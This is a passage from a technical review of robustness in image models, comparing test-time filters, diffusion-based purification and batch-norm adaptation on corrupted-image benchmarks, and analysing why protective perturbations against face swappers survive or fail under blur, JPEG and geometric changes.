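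These results are largely explained by the correction being a filter, which multiplies each wave pattern in the image by some factor. Blur does the same, with small factors for fine patterns, so a filter can restore any pattern the blur hasn't wiped out completely. For example, if a blur leaves a pattern at 40% of its strength, a factor of 2.5 restores it. Glass blur also swaps nearby pixels at random, which no filter can reverse, so the gain there presumably comes from undoing its smoothing.

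Noise is harder to correct because it is added to the picture, and at any given scale the filter strengthens or weakens both by the same factor. The filter can suppress scales where noise dominates, but it then loses the picture's detail there.

The filter treats all parts of an image alike, so it cannot target the parts that snowflakes cover. JPEG compression discards information, and sharpening what remains also strengthens the edges of the compression blocks. The classifier was already right on 89% of the images with altered brightness, so there was little to correct.

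Before any fitting, the random filter already provides 4.5 of the 5.9 points gained overall and nearly 15 of the 17 gained on zoom blur. This large effect is odd for a random filter and may depend on the range from which its weights are drawn. Fitting matters more for mild noise. At the lowest severity of Gaussian noise, five steps raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.1%.

The filter's narrow form helps mainly because the self-supervised loss tracks classification error imperfectly. Tsai and colleagues also tried a correction that could change every pixel freely. It greatly lowered the loss but reduced classification error by only 0.3 points. When they fitted both corrections with the correct labels instead, the free correction became the better one, lowering the error from 58.2% to 42.0%, while the filter lowered it to 49.6%.

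The pattern does not hold for larger photographs. On ImageNet-C, the corruption error of a ResNet-50 relative to AlexNet fell from 74.7 to 64.0 on pixelation, but hardly changed on defocus blur (73.6 to 73.7) or zoom blur (80.0 to 79.7). The error on JPEG compression, which had risen on CIFAR-10-C, fell from 77.0 to 73.5. A 3×3 filter spans almost a tenth of the width of a CIFAR image but only about 1% of a 224-pixel photograph, which is probably too little to reverse a wide blur. The paper's weather results for ImageNet-C are hard to use because some row labels may be wrong. It reports a relative error of 78 on brightness for the uncorrected network, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich found 57.

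### Adding noise and regenerating the picture

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this into a defence called DiffPure. It begins with the attacked image and adds some noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ grows. There should be enough noise to hide the perturbation but not the object. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. It was trained on clean photographs, so the fine detail it fills in should look like the detail in those photographs. The classifier receives the denoised image.

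A larger $t$ adds more noise, which hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture, and the model has to fill in whatever is missing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, argue that an ordinary diffusion model can't avoid this trade-off, and train one to turn noisy attacked images directly into clean ones. They also question DiffPure's reported robustness. Nie and colleagues had computed gradients through the whole regeneration and still found DiffPure more robust than adversarial training, often by a wide margin, but Li, Sun and colleagues consider the adaptive attacks in such evaluations too weak. Weak adaptive attacks had also made the Barrage look strong.

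Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, adapted the method to ordinary damage. Their Diffusion-Driven Adaptation (DDA) adds two safeguards. The first keeps the new picture close to the old one in its broad outlines. With $B$ for a strong blur and $\hat{x}$ for the model's current guess at the clean image, each step includes a small correction:

$$x_{t-1} \leftarrow x_{t-1} - w\,\nabla_{x_t}\left\|B(x) - B(\hat{x})\right\|_2$$

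The number $w$ sets the size of the correction. As a second safeguard, DDA runs the classifier on both the original and the regenerated image and averages the two sets of probabilities, so a poor regeneration does less harm.

*SteeringTTA* (Yu, Oh and colleagues, 2025) builds on DDA. It runs four regenerations of each image in parallel and scores them by the classifier's confidence in the labels that seemed likely at the start. It periodically drops low-scoring versions and copies high-scoring ones, then keeps the best version at the end.

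### Where regeneration helps and where it harms

Yu and colleagues compared the three methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with a ResNet-50 as the classifier. They used only 500 images per corruption, in five sets of 100, so a single accuracy can have a standard error of about two points. All figures are percentages.

| Corruption | No correction | DiffPure | DDA | SteeringTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
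| Gaussian noise | 5.2 | 5.0 | 50.4 | 52.6 |
| Shot noise | 8.2 | 6.0 | 51.4 | 53.4 |
| Impulse noise | 6.0 | 4.4 | 49.6 | 50.6 |
| Defocus blur | 12.0 | 2.0 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Glass blur | 5.8 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 11.0 |
| Motion blur | 12.8 | 5.6 | 13.0 | 12.8 |
| Zoom blur | 21.2 | 9.8 | 23.4 | 23.8 |
| Snow | 16.8 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 21.6 |
| Frost | 20.8 | 12.8 | 27.6 | 29.4 |
| Fog | 21.4 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
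| Brightness | 54.8 | 42.6 | 55.0 | 52.8 |
| Contrast | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Elastic warping | 14.6 | 18.6 | 34.2 | 33.8 |
| Pixelation | 30.4 | 24.6 | 47.8 | 49.8 |
| JPEG | 43.2 | 43.2 | 50.2 | 49.0 |
| Average | 18.4 | 12.9 | 31.1 | 31.6 |

DDA improves the average by almost 13 points, and the three noise corruptions account for 70% of that gain. Elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG account for most of the rest. On the other nine corruptions, the mean gain is only 1.5 points, and results on fog get worse.

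This fits the way DDA works, which is to preserve broad structure and replace fine detail. It can repair damage in the fine detail, but fog and low contrast alter the broad structure, which the first safeguard copies into the new picture. Yu and colleagues give the example of a frosted photograph of a salamander. DDA strengthened the frost pattern until the classifier labelled the photograph a spider web, and the correct label dropped out of its top 25. That photograph isn't typical, since accuracy on frost rose by seven points overall.

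The small gain on blur is more surprising, because a diffusion model should be good at generating sharp detail. Perhaps the model adds little detail because many good photographs have soft backgrounds, and a smooth image may already fit the distribution it learned.

DiffPure lowers accuracy on 12 of the 15 corruptions. It lacks both safeguards, and the small amount of noise it adds suits faint perturbations better than heavy damage. Accuracy on fog drops from 21.4% to 1.6%, probably because the added noise has a fixed strength. Suppose the brightness of an object varies by 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If fog cuts the variation to 0.05, the noise is twice as large as the variation, and the diffusion model has to generate most of the classifier's input rather than recover it from the image.

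SteeringTTA's advantage over DDA is half a percentage point, or about 38 of 7,500 images. Choosing better among regenerated versions wouldn't help much. When Yu and colleagues used the true label to score the versions, which no real system could do, average accuracy rose to 33.5%. But accuracy stayed at 18.2% on fog and 2.2% on contrast, apparently because none of the four versions was much good on those corruptions.

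*GDA* (2024) has a less favourable result for DDA. Its authors also used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C:

| Corruption group | No correction (%) | DiffPure (%) | DDA (%) | GDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 23.6 | 17.0 | 33.4 | 37.0 |
| Blur | 30.5 | 9.3 | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| Weather | 45.1 | 11.4 | 39.7 | 46.5 |
| Digital | 50.1 | 25.6 | 47.9 | 52.0 |

In these tests, DDA improves scores on noise but lowers them in the other three groups. The uncorrected scores are much higher than in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, so the damage was presumably milder on average. Regenerating an image always loses some real detail, and there is less to gain when the damage is mild. GDA, which also guides the diffusion model by style and content, improves scores in all four groups, though by only 1.4 points on weather.

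### Adapting the classifier instead

Other methods leave the image unchanged and adjust the classifier to the test images, again without labels. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, August 2026) compared three of them on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, with 10,000 images for each.

All three adjust batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts the mean of each feature channel and divides by its standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation normally come from the training data, but BN-adapt computes them from the current test batch. TENT does the same, then takes one training step per batch to make the classifier's predictions more confident. EATA also takes such steps, but skips images that the classifier is too uncertain about or that resemble earlier ones.

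The table gives the average gain in accuracy over the unadapted classifier, in percentage points.

| Corruption group | BN-adapt | TENT | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 25.9 | 28.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur | 14.4 | 15.4 | 14.5 |
| Digital | 7.3 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| Weather | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| All 75 conditions | 12.2 | 13.3 | 12.3 |

TENT's accuracy gains grow with severity, from four percentage points at the lowest level to 25 at the highest. On the hardest condition, the strongest impulse noise, it raises accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%.

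Each method lowers accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, all of them mild changes on which the unadapted classifier is already at least 90% accurate. Six of these conditions are common to every method, namely brightness at the three lowest severities and fog, contrast and defocus blur at the lowest. BN-adapt and EATA also lower accuracy on fog at the second severity. The losses are small. At the lowest severity of brightness, TENT lowers accuracy by 1.1 points and BN-adapt by 0.8.

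The pattern of gains and losses across the 75 conditions looks almost the same for all three methods, so Guha Majumdar and Saha conclude that the corruption matters more than the choice of method. This holds for their results, but all three methods rely mainly on recomputing the means and standard deviations, which alone provides 12.2 of TENT's 13.3 points.

The choice of method matters much more when a model has no batch statistics to recompute. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-50 of this kind in *Exploring Structured Semantic Priors Underlying Diffusion Score for Test-time Adaptation*. On the strongest fog in ImageNet-C, TENT reduced its accuracy from 34.0% to 3.5%, while EATA raised it to 55.6%.

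Their own method, DUSA, makes an interesting contrast with DDA because it also relies on a diffusion model, but uses it to train the classifier. It adds noise $\varepsilon$ to the test image and asks the diffusion model to predict that noise once for each likely class $y$. The classifier's probabilities $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ then weight the predictions:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\left\|\varepsilon - \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\varepsilon_y(x_t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

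Here $\varepsilon_y(x_t)$ is the prediction for class $y$. Lowering the loss moves probability towards classes that explain the image well. The version that needs less compute improved results on all 15 corruptions at the highest severity, raising the average from 31.4% to 53.0%. On the two corruptions where regeneration failed, results rose from 34.0% to 63.0% for fog and from 36.3% to 54.3% for contrast. A diffusion model can therefore help with fog as long as the system doesn't have to generate a fog-free picture.

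The adaptation gains and the fitted filter's gains are both reported as CIFAR-10-C results, but they aren't directly comparable. Without correction, Guha Majumdar and Saha's classifier averages 73.5% accuracy, while Tsai and colleagues' averages 41.8% and, on defocus blur, barely beats the 10% expected from guessing. Tsai and colleagues generated their own corrupted images with a general software package. Its settings may suit larger photographs, since a blur that softens a 224-pixel image can erase almost everything in a 32-pixel one.

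The paper fairly compares the two methods on the same images. Recomputing the batch statistics lowered the error from 58.2% to 38.5%, the filter lowered it to 52.4%, and using both lowered it to 37.4%. On this benchmark, a designer who can adjust the classifier therefore has much less need to correct the input.

Methods that rely on batch statistics need a suitable batch. In the main tests of the August 2026 study, every batch held 200 images with the same corruption at the same severity. Gao and colleagues found that model adaptation gets worse when batches are small, images arrive in a correlated order, or several corruptions are mixed together. DDA avoids these problems by treating each image separately, so it may suit a service that receives single photographs with unrelated damage, particularly if most of that damage is noise.

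## Why gains differ between families

Defences that otherwise have little in common are repeatedly weak against the same families. Blur removes most protective perturbations, learned sampling gains least on geometric changes, and training on noise can make classifiers less accurate on fog. No single explanation accounts for all these results. The table lists five possible explanations and separates what follows from the formulas, what experiments have measured and what is still conjecture.

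| Explanation | Derived | Measured | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal survival | Blur removes fine patterns, additive noise removes nothing | Perturbations with less fine detail withstand removal better | This is why blur training covers noise but not the reverse |
| Rounding | JPEG sets small coefficients to zero | Fine detail loses more energy than broad patterns | This is why JPEG is harder to withstand than reduced colour precision |
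| Alignment | One perturbation has to serve conflicting gradients | Classifiers generalise worst on rotations | This limits the gains on geometric changes |
| Overlap | Averaging shifted copies gives a blur | Similarity to the training changes predicts error on most corruptions | The same holds for protective perturbations |
| Reliance on broad patterns | – | Noise training lowers accuracy on fog and contrast | The frequency content of fog is the reason |

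### What is left of a perturbation

When a perturbation $\delta$ is small, a smooth transformation $t$ acts on it almost linearly:

$$t(x+\delta) \approx t(x) + J_t(x)\,\delta$$

The Jacobian $J_t(x)$ is a grid of numbers with one row per output value and one column per input value. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that input, so $J_t(x)\,\delta$ is what remains of the perturbation after the transformation. The formulas for the six families give the Jacobian directly, as long as the random draw stays fixed and no pixel reaches 0 or 1.

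| Change | Jacobian | Effect on the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian or uniform noise | Identity | None |
| Salt or pepper noise | 0 at the pixels it hits, 1 elsewhere | Disappears at those pixels only |
| Colour-space noise, grey mixing | A separate 3×3 block for each pixel | Channels mix, spatial pattern stays |
| Box, Gaussian or motion blur | Convolution with the kernel | Fine detail weakens |
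| Brightness | One constant | Grows or shrinks evenly |
| Solarising | −1 in bright areas, 1 elsewhere | Changes sign in bright areas |
| Flip, crop, affine change | Moves or interpolates pixels | Moves |

Grey mixing can still remove a perturbation. If the weights for red, green and blue are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, adding 0.04 to red and subtracting 0.02 from green leaves the grey value unchanged.

Survival is only half of the matter, because the face swapper $F$ also has to respond to what is left:

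$$F(t(x+\delta)) - F(t(x)) \approx J_F(t(x))\,J_t(x)\,\delta$$

Here $J_F$ is the swapper's sensitivity, measured at the transformed photograph. A perturbation can therefore fail because the transformation removed it, or because the swapper is less sensitive to it in the transformed photograph. The transformation formulas predict only the removal.

Yao and colleagues' averages for plain PGD allow a rough check. A perturbation's effect is the drop in identity similarity compared with an unprotected photograph put through the same transformation. When neither photograph is transformed, the drop is 0.349.

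| Change after protection | Drop in identity similarity | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-space | 0.201 | 58% |
| Stylisation | 0.179 | 51% |
| Noise | 0.144 | 41% |
| Compression | 0.125 | 36% |
| Geometric | 0.075 | 21% |
| Blur | 0.025 | 7% |

Blur comes last, as the Jacobian suggests, but noise doesn't fit that explanation. Additive noise leaves the whole perturbation intact, yet the noise family removes more than half of the perturbation's effect. Most of that loss must come from how the swapper responds to noise, since salt and pepper noise erase only scattered pixels. Classifiers have a related weakness, because features that stay stable under noise or fog become rarer in the deeper layers of a network (*Suppress and Diversify*, 2026).

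### Blur covers noise, but noise does not cover blur

A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies a wave pattern of frequency $f$, in cycles per pixel, by

$$H(f) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

With $\sigma = 2$, a wave that repeats every 20 pixels ($f = 0.05$) keeps $e^{-0.197}$, or 82%, of its strength, while one that repeats every four pixels ($f = 0.25$) keeps $e^{-4.93}$, or 0.7%. If both start at the usual limit of 0.05, the blur reduces the broad wave to 0.041 and the fine one to 0.0004, about a tenth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

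Blur has the same effect on training. If $g$ is the gradient at the transformed photograph, the gradient that reaches the perturbation is $J_t^{\top} g$. For a symmetric blur, this is a blurred copy of $g$ with hardly any fine detail, so PGD builds the perturbation mainly from broad patterns. The Jacobian of additive noise is the identity, so $g$ reaches the perturbation unchanged and PGD can still build fine patterns.

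This gives a simple explanation for the asymmetry in the face-protection matrix. A perturbation made of broad patterns survives both blur and noise. One trained on noise survives noise, but blur removes any fine detail in it. The weak point is the assumption that noise-trained perturbations consist largely of fine detail, which a plot of their frequencies would test.

The same reasoning helps explain two of the other poor training choices. Sharpening with a factor of 2 multiplies each pattern by $2 - H(f)$. If the sharpening filter used the blur above, the broad wave would grow by 18% and the fine one would nearly double, so training would favour the patterns that other changes destroy. Solarising reverses the perturbation in bright areas, so a perturbation trained for solarising has the wrong sign in those areas of an unsolarised photograph.

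The results for hue shifts are harder to explain. Hue shifts mix the colour channels but leave the spatial pattern unchanged, so training on them should do little harm, yet it produced some of the worst perturbations in the matrix. Different hue shifts may rotate the same colour change in conflicting directions, or the conversion to HSV may have erratic gradients near grey, where hue is undefined. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation.

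Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, found a weaker version of the asymmetry in classifiers. Training a network on blurred images made it slightly robust to noise, while training on most other changes helped only against the same change. They suggest that blur training makes the first layer combine larger patches of pixels, which averages out some noise. This explanation is also a conjecture, and it concerns a network being trained, whereas the face swapper stays fixed while PGD computes the perturbation.

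### Perturbations with less fine detail

In *BlurGuard*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) tested signal survival more directly by blurring the perturbation itself before adding it to the image. Their method, which protects images against editing with Stable Diffusion, divides the picture into regions and fits a blur strength for each, so that the protected image has roughly the same mix of broad and fine patterns as the original. They then tried seven ways of removing the perturbation, from JPEG to diffusion models, and kept the weakest result for each image.

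The scores below compare the edit of the protected image with the edit of the original. LPIPS is a perceptual distance, and higher values of both LPIPS and FID mean better protection. The frequency penalty is the part of the training loss that keeps the mix of patterns close to the original's.

| Blur applied to the perturbation | Frequency penalty | Worst-case LPIPS | Worst-case FID |
|---|---|---|---|
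| None | Yes | 0.19 | 65.9 |
| σ = 0.5 | Yes | 0.22 | 79.7 |
| σ = 1.0 | Yes | 0.31 | 94.0 |
| Fitted for each region | Yes | 0.32 | 107.9 |
| None | No | 0.27 | 92.2 |
| Fitted | No | 0.40 | 114.0 |

Some of the improvement across the first three rows, which looks like a dose-response curve, may only undo harm from the penalty, because an unblurred perturbation does much better without it. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because their structural similarity to the original image is almost the same. Between them, the fitted blur raises LPIPS from 0.27 to 0.40, though the two versions may also differ in how they take their gradient steps.

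Blurring weakens the protection's initial effect. Before any removal, the complete BlurGuard method has an FID of 116, compared with 202 for PhotoGuard, the unblurred method it builds on. After removal, the figures are 108 and 92. BlurGuard keeps 93% of its effect and PhotoGuard 46%, but much of that difference is because BlurGuard starts with a weaker effect.

*Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025) found that resizing mainly changes fine detail, as expected, but that the diffusion-based purifier GrIDPure also changes broad patterns considerably. A linear filter can't reproduce this effect, because a diffusion model replaces parts of the picture with content that is likely given its training data.

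The argument also counts against blurring images to defend a classifier. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that PGD's perturbations spread across all frequencies against an ordinary classifier but concentrate in the low frequencies against an adversarially trained one. An attacker who expects a blur can therefore use broad, low-frequency patterns, which fits the 0% accuracy of the blur-only defence on Imagenette.

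### Rounding one JPEG block

After separating brightness from colour, JPEG rounds the strengths of 64 wave patterns in each block of 8×8 pixels. If $F_{u,v}$ is the strength of one pattern, the value after decoding is

$$\hat F_{u,v} = Q_{u,v}\,\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{F_{u,v}}{Q_{u,v}}\right)$$

The step $Q_{u,v}$ is generally larger for finer patterns. Any coefficient smaller than half a step becomes zero.

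Suppose a perturbation adds one of these waves to a block, changing pixels by up to about 8 of the 256 levels. For a wave that varies both across and down, the coefficient is about four times the amplitude, or about 32. The steps and the clean coefficients in this example are invented.

| Pattern | Step | Clean coefficient | With perturbation | After JPEG: clean | After JPEG: perturbed | Difference left |
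|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, in smooth skin | 100 | 6 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine, in hair | 100 | 30 | 62 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Broad | 12 | 200 | 232 | 204 | 228 | 24 |

In smooth skin, JPEG removes the perturbation completely because the perturbed coefficient is 38, below the threshold of 50. In hair, the same perturbation pushes the coefficient past 50, and JPEG makes the perturbation three times as strong. The broad wave keeps three-quarters of its size after compression.

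Rounding does not always weaken a perturbation. If the clean coefficients were spread evenly over a rounding step of 100, a perturbation of 32 would make 32% of them jump by 100, so the average change would still be 32. JPEG removes fine perturbations because the fine coefficients of most photographs, especially in smooth areas, lie close to zero and still round to zero after a small change.

This may explain why reduced colour precision, which rounds pixel values, is easier to withstand than JPEG. Pixel values are spread over much of the range. With eight levels the step is 0.125, so a change of 0.05 moves about 40% of the pixels by a full step. The average change is still 0.05, and the rounding adds mostly noise. In the matrix, perturbations trained on other changes do clearly better against reduced precision than against JPEG, which fits this explanation.

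*MetaCloak-JPEG* measured how much energy survives JPEG compression at different frequencies. At quality 50, the finest patterns kept 56.5% of their energy, while the broadest kept at least 95%. The paper also reports that 60 to 80% of the protective signal is lost. That is more than the 43.5% lost from the finest patterns, so the two figures probably measure different things. The experiments used only four images.

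The paper's account of its training is also incomplete. The method applies real rounding when compressing the image but computes the gradient as if rounding changed nothing. The paper says this teaches the optimiser which patterns survive compression, but a pattern that JPEG has erased gets the same gradient as one it has kept. The broader patterns in the finished perturbation may come partly from the Gaussian blurs in the training mix. Running the method without those blurs would show whether they do.

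### One perturbation in several positions

Blur weakens a perturbation, whereas flips and crops move it with the face. Its effect would stay the same if the network's sensitivity moved with it too, but a network's filters are generally not symmetrical, so a mirrored pattern can have a different effect on a mirrored face.

When PGD trains on $K$ versions of the photograph, it follows the average of the gradients after moving each one back into place:

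$$\bar g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_{t_k}^{\top} g_k$$

For example, raising one pixel beside the left eye by one level might increase the loss by 3 units in the original photograph but lower it by 2 in the mirrored one, where the same pixel appears on the other side. No single value of the pixel suits both versions. The average change in loss is positive, so PGD raises the pixel, which makes the perturbation weaker on the mirrored photograph.

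The cost of many such conflicts is easy to estimate if the gradients behave like random numbers of equal size. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two of them. To a first approximation, each version then gets this share of the effect that a perturbation made for it alone would have:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}}$$

The share is 71% with two unrelated gradients and 33% with nine, but it is 75% with nine gradients that have a correlation of 0.5. Gradients can conflict in every family, but the conflict should be worst for changes that leave them misaligned. This would help explain why EOLT gains only 13% on geometric changes. Vertical flips also leave less to gain there, because they defeat the swapper on their own.

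Zaidi and colleagues trained a network on some people's faces, both transformed and untransformed, then tested whether it could recognise transformed faces of other people. Training on a few people was enough for colour changes, but for rotations by 90 and 180 degrees, adding more people raised accuracy on the others by only a few points. They suggest this is because rotations rearrange distant parts of an object, which such networks handle poorly. Lao and colleagues also found that features realigned less well after rotations than after shifts.

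Small shifts connect this argument to blur. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, wanted a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of an image. They assumed that the gradient hardly changes when the image moves by up to ten pixels. Moving the gradients back and averaging them with weights $w_{ij}$ then amounts to a convolution:

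$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,T_{-i,-j}(g) = W * g$$

Here $T_{-i,-j}$ undoes a shift of $i$ and $j$ pixels, and the kernel $W$ holds the weights. The result is a blurred gradient, as in blur training. The method needs one gradient per step instead of one for each shifted copy. Without access to the defences, the best attack built on it fooled eight of them 82% of the time on average.

Nearly all perturbations trained outside the blur family fail against blur, whereas training on crops or shifts should protect against it if the same assumption held for face swappers. The swapper's gradient may move with the face, in which case moving the gradient back restores the original and leaves nothing to average out. Crops also change the scale, and the crops in the matrix may be larger than ten pixels.

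EOLT is a bigger problem for the alignment argument because it does slightly better than plain PGD on the untouched photograph. A perturbation that serves many transformations should do worse there than one made for that photograph alone. Avoiding hue shifts and other harmful choices can reduce this disadvantage but can't turn it into a gain, so EOLT must have some other benefit.

### Similarity between training and test changes

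Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that training helps against a corruption if some of the training images look similar to the corrupted ones. This explanation doesn't depend on perturbations.

They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, each with one basic change, and tested them on motion blur. No training image had motion blur. Training on shifts, shears or rotations nevertheless lowered the error clearly, while the colour changes (posterising, equalising and solarising) gave no gain. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each image, and an average of shifted copies is a blur:

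$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} x_{p+q_i} = \sum_q k_q\,x_{p+q}$$

where $q_i$ is the shift of copy $i$ and $k_q$ the share of copies with shift $q$. A geometric change had turned into a blur without anybody putting blur on the list.

To measure such similarity, Mintun and colleagues take the features $\hat f$ from the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier. They describe a change $t$ by the average shift it causes in those features:

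$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\right]$$

The distance from a set of training changes $A$ to a corruption is then the distance to the closest member:

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\left\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c\left[f(c)\right]\right\|$$

where $c$ runs over random draws of the corruption. They chose the closest member instead of the average because a network can learn from rare examples. When they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the images had it.

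They compared this distance with test error for 512 training schemes, formed from all subsets of five geometric and four colour changes. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the schemes in the same order, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The values that Mintun and colleagues give for single corruptions are uneven:

| Corruption | Rank correlation |
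|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.90 |
| Motion blur | 0.86 |
| Elastic warping | 0.77 |
| Fog | 0.68 |
| Contrast | 0.66 |
| Pixelation | 0.35 |
| JPEG | 0.33 |
| Brightness | 0.27 |

So the distance is a poor predictor of results on pixelation, JPEG and brightness. The paper suggests that brightness may be hard to capture in averaged features because it is a single property that varies a lot between images. On fog, the distance correlates fairly well with results across the 512 schemes, but it fails to predict the result for AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image edits.

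Transformations from different families can also be similar. Solarising, which this report classes as a stylisation, was close to impulse noise because both put bright pixels into the image, and including solarising lowered the error on impulse noise.

Part of the benefit may come from the batch statistics discussed under test-time adaptation. When Mintun and colleagues kept a network's weights fixed and recomputed only its normalisation statistics on the altered training images, error still correlated with the distance, though less strongly.

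### Sampling often or sampling at all

The classifier results seem to contradict EOLT, whose advantage comes entirely from how often it samples each transformation. For a classifier, the presence of a similar edit in training matters much more than how often it appears. Mintun and colleagues sorted 100,000 random edits by their distance to the test corruptions. Compared with sampling from all the edits, training on only the closest ones raised accuracy by about one point, and training on only the farthest lowered it by about five.

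Face protection and classifier training differ in capacity. A classifier has millions of weights and can learn to handle a rare edit without forgetting the common ones. A perturbation has one value per colour channel at each pixel and a strict size limit, so making it more robust to one transformation may make it less robust to another. This would explain why uniform sampling weakens face protection so much but does almost no harm in classifier training. If so, EOLT's advantage over uniform EOT should shrink as the size limit grows, which would be easy to test.

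### Noise training and fog

Frequencies also help explain why noise training has side effects. Yin and colleagues compared several networks on CIFAR-10-C. They ran AutoAugment without its brightness and contrast edits because the test includes both. The fourth column shows a network whose input always passes through a filter that removes fine detail.

| Corruption | Ordinary (%) | Gaussian noise training (%) | Fine detail removed (%) | AutoAugment (%) |
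|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 74 | 78 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 89 | 88 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 86 | 85 |
| JPEG | 80 | 91 | 84 | 81 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 82 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 69 | 95 |

Noise training gains 24 points on shot noise but loses 18 on fog and 25 on contrast. Yin and colleagues blame the losses on the network's greater reliance on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb most. They measured where each corruption does its damage by the share of its energy at high frequencies:

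$$\frac{\left\|H(C(x)-x)\right\|^2}{\left\|C(x)-x\right\|^2}$$

Here $C(x)$ is the corrupted image and $H$ is a filter that keeps only fine detail. Noise training tended to help more when this share was higher.

The filter column is the best evidence for a causal link, because removing fine detail forces a network to use broad patterns and produces the same combination of gains on noise and losses on fog and contrast. When the researchers added single waves of fixed strength to the images, the noise-trained network tolerated fine waves much better than the ordinary network did, but it tolerated the broadest waves slightly worse.

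Later results are consistent with this. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), removing low-frequency components improved accuracy under mild fog by up to 40%. *FastDINOv2* (2025) started training on low-frequency images and added fine detail later. The network handled brightness, contrast, fog and frost better but was more sensitive to noise. Jang and Tong (2024) suggest in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* that ordinary networks may depend on fine detail because their training photographs are sharp.

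The noise training of Yin and colleagues lowered contrast accuracy on ImageNet-C from 44% to 36%, whereas the learned noise of Rusak and colleagues raised it from 39% to 43%. A likely reason for the difference is that Rusak and colleagues left half of each batch clean, while Yin and colleagues added noise to every image, though often only a little.

A corruption's spatial frequency can also matter more than its family. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C and tested the correlated version of learned noise training on it. The next table shows four of the benchmark's noise types. Blue-noise samples are scattered single pixels, while the other three contain much broader patches.

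| Noise type | Error, ordinary training (%) | Error, learned noise training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-noise samples | 68.6 | 35.8 |
| Perlin noise | 34.3 | 35.2 |
| Brown noise | 37.5 | 41.0 |
| Plasma noise | 71.7 | 75.5 |

Training on noise nearly halves the error on the fine type and slightly raises it on the broad ones. The two networks had different training settings, so the small increases may mean little, but there is certainly no gain on the broad types. The blue-noise result also shows a failure of the distance measure, which had placed this corruption far from those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues note that blue noise resembles impulse noise, but with dark pixels.

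The frequency explanation fails in one experiment. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise" with the same average strength as real fog at every frequency. By their argument, this should have helped against fog, but accuracy on the strongest fog fell from 74% to 46%, even though the network had become more tolerant of single broad waves. They suggest that a network can safely ignore fine detail, but not the broad patterns that carry most of a natural image. Fog also lowers contrast and covers the picture in coherent patches, and random waves of the right strength reproduce neither effect.

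### Median blur, and experiments that would separate the explanations

Median blur is hard to reconcile with almost every explanation. It is best at removing isolated extreme values. In an example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a median filter reduced the average error from salt-and-pepper noise to 0.15 grey levels, while a Gaussian blur left 9.56. On protected photographs, median blur removes perturbations about as well as other blurs do. But perturbations trained on median blur don't carry over to box or Gaussian blur, although the blurred pictures look similar and lose similar detail. Signal survival and overlap both predict that these perturbations should carry over.

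The difference may lie in the gradient, which a median filter passes to only one pixel in each neighbourhood. PGD can still find a perturbation, since *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) attacked classifiers of handwritten digits through median filters of several sizes, and the perturbations were no larger on average than without a filter. The more likely problem is that the perturbation fits the median filter too closely.

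To test this, training could apply the real median filter to the photograph but use the gradient of a box blur, as in BPDA. If the perturbations then withstood other blurs, the sparse gradient would be the cause of the earlier failure, and if they still failed, the cause would have to be the filtered image itself.

Another experiment would test whether blur weakens protection by removing the perturbation or by making the swapper respond less to it. The perturbation that remains after a blur, $t(x+\delta) - t(x)$, would be added to the sharp, unprotected photograph before swapping the face. If the identity similarity were close to the unprotected score, the blur would have removed the useful part of the perturbation. If it were much lower, the remainder would still work on a sharp photograph, and the swapper would be responding less to it in a blurred one. The equivalent test for a flip is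 to flip the photograph back. This restores the perturbation exactly, so any protection lost under a flip must come from the swapper's response.

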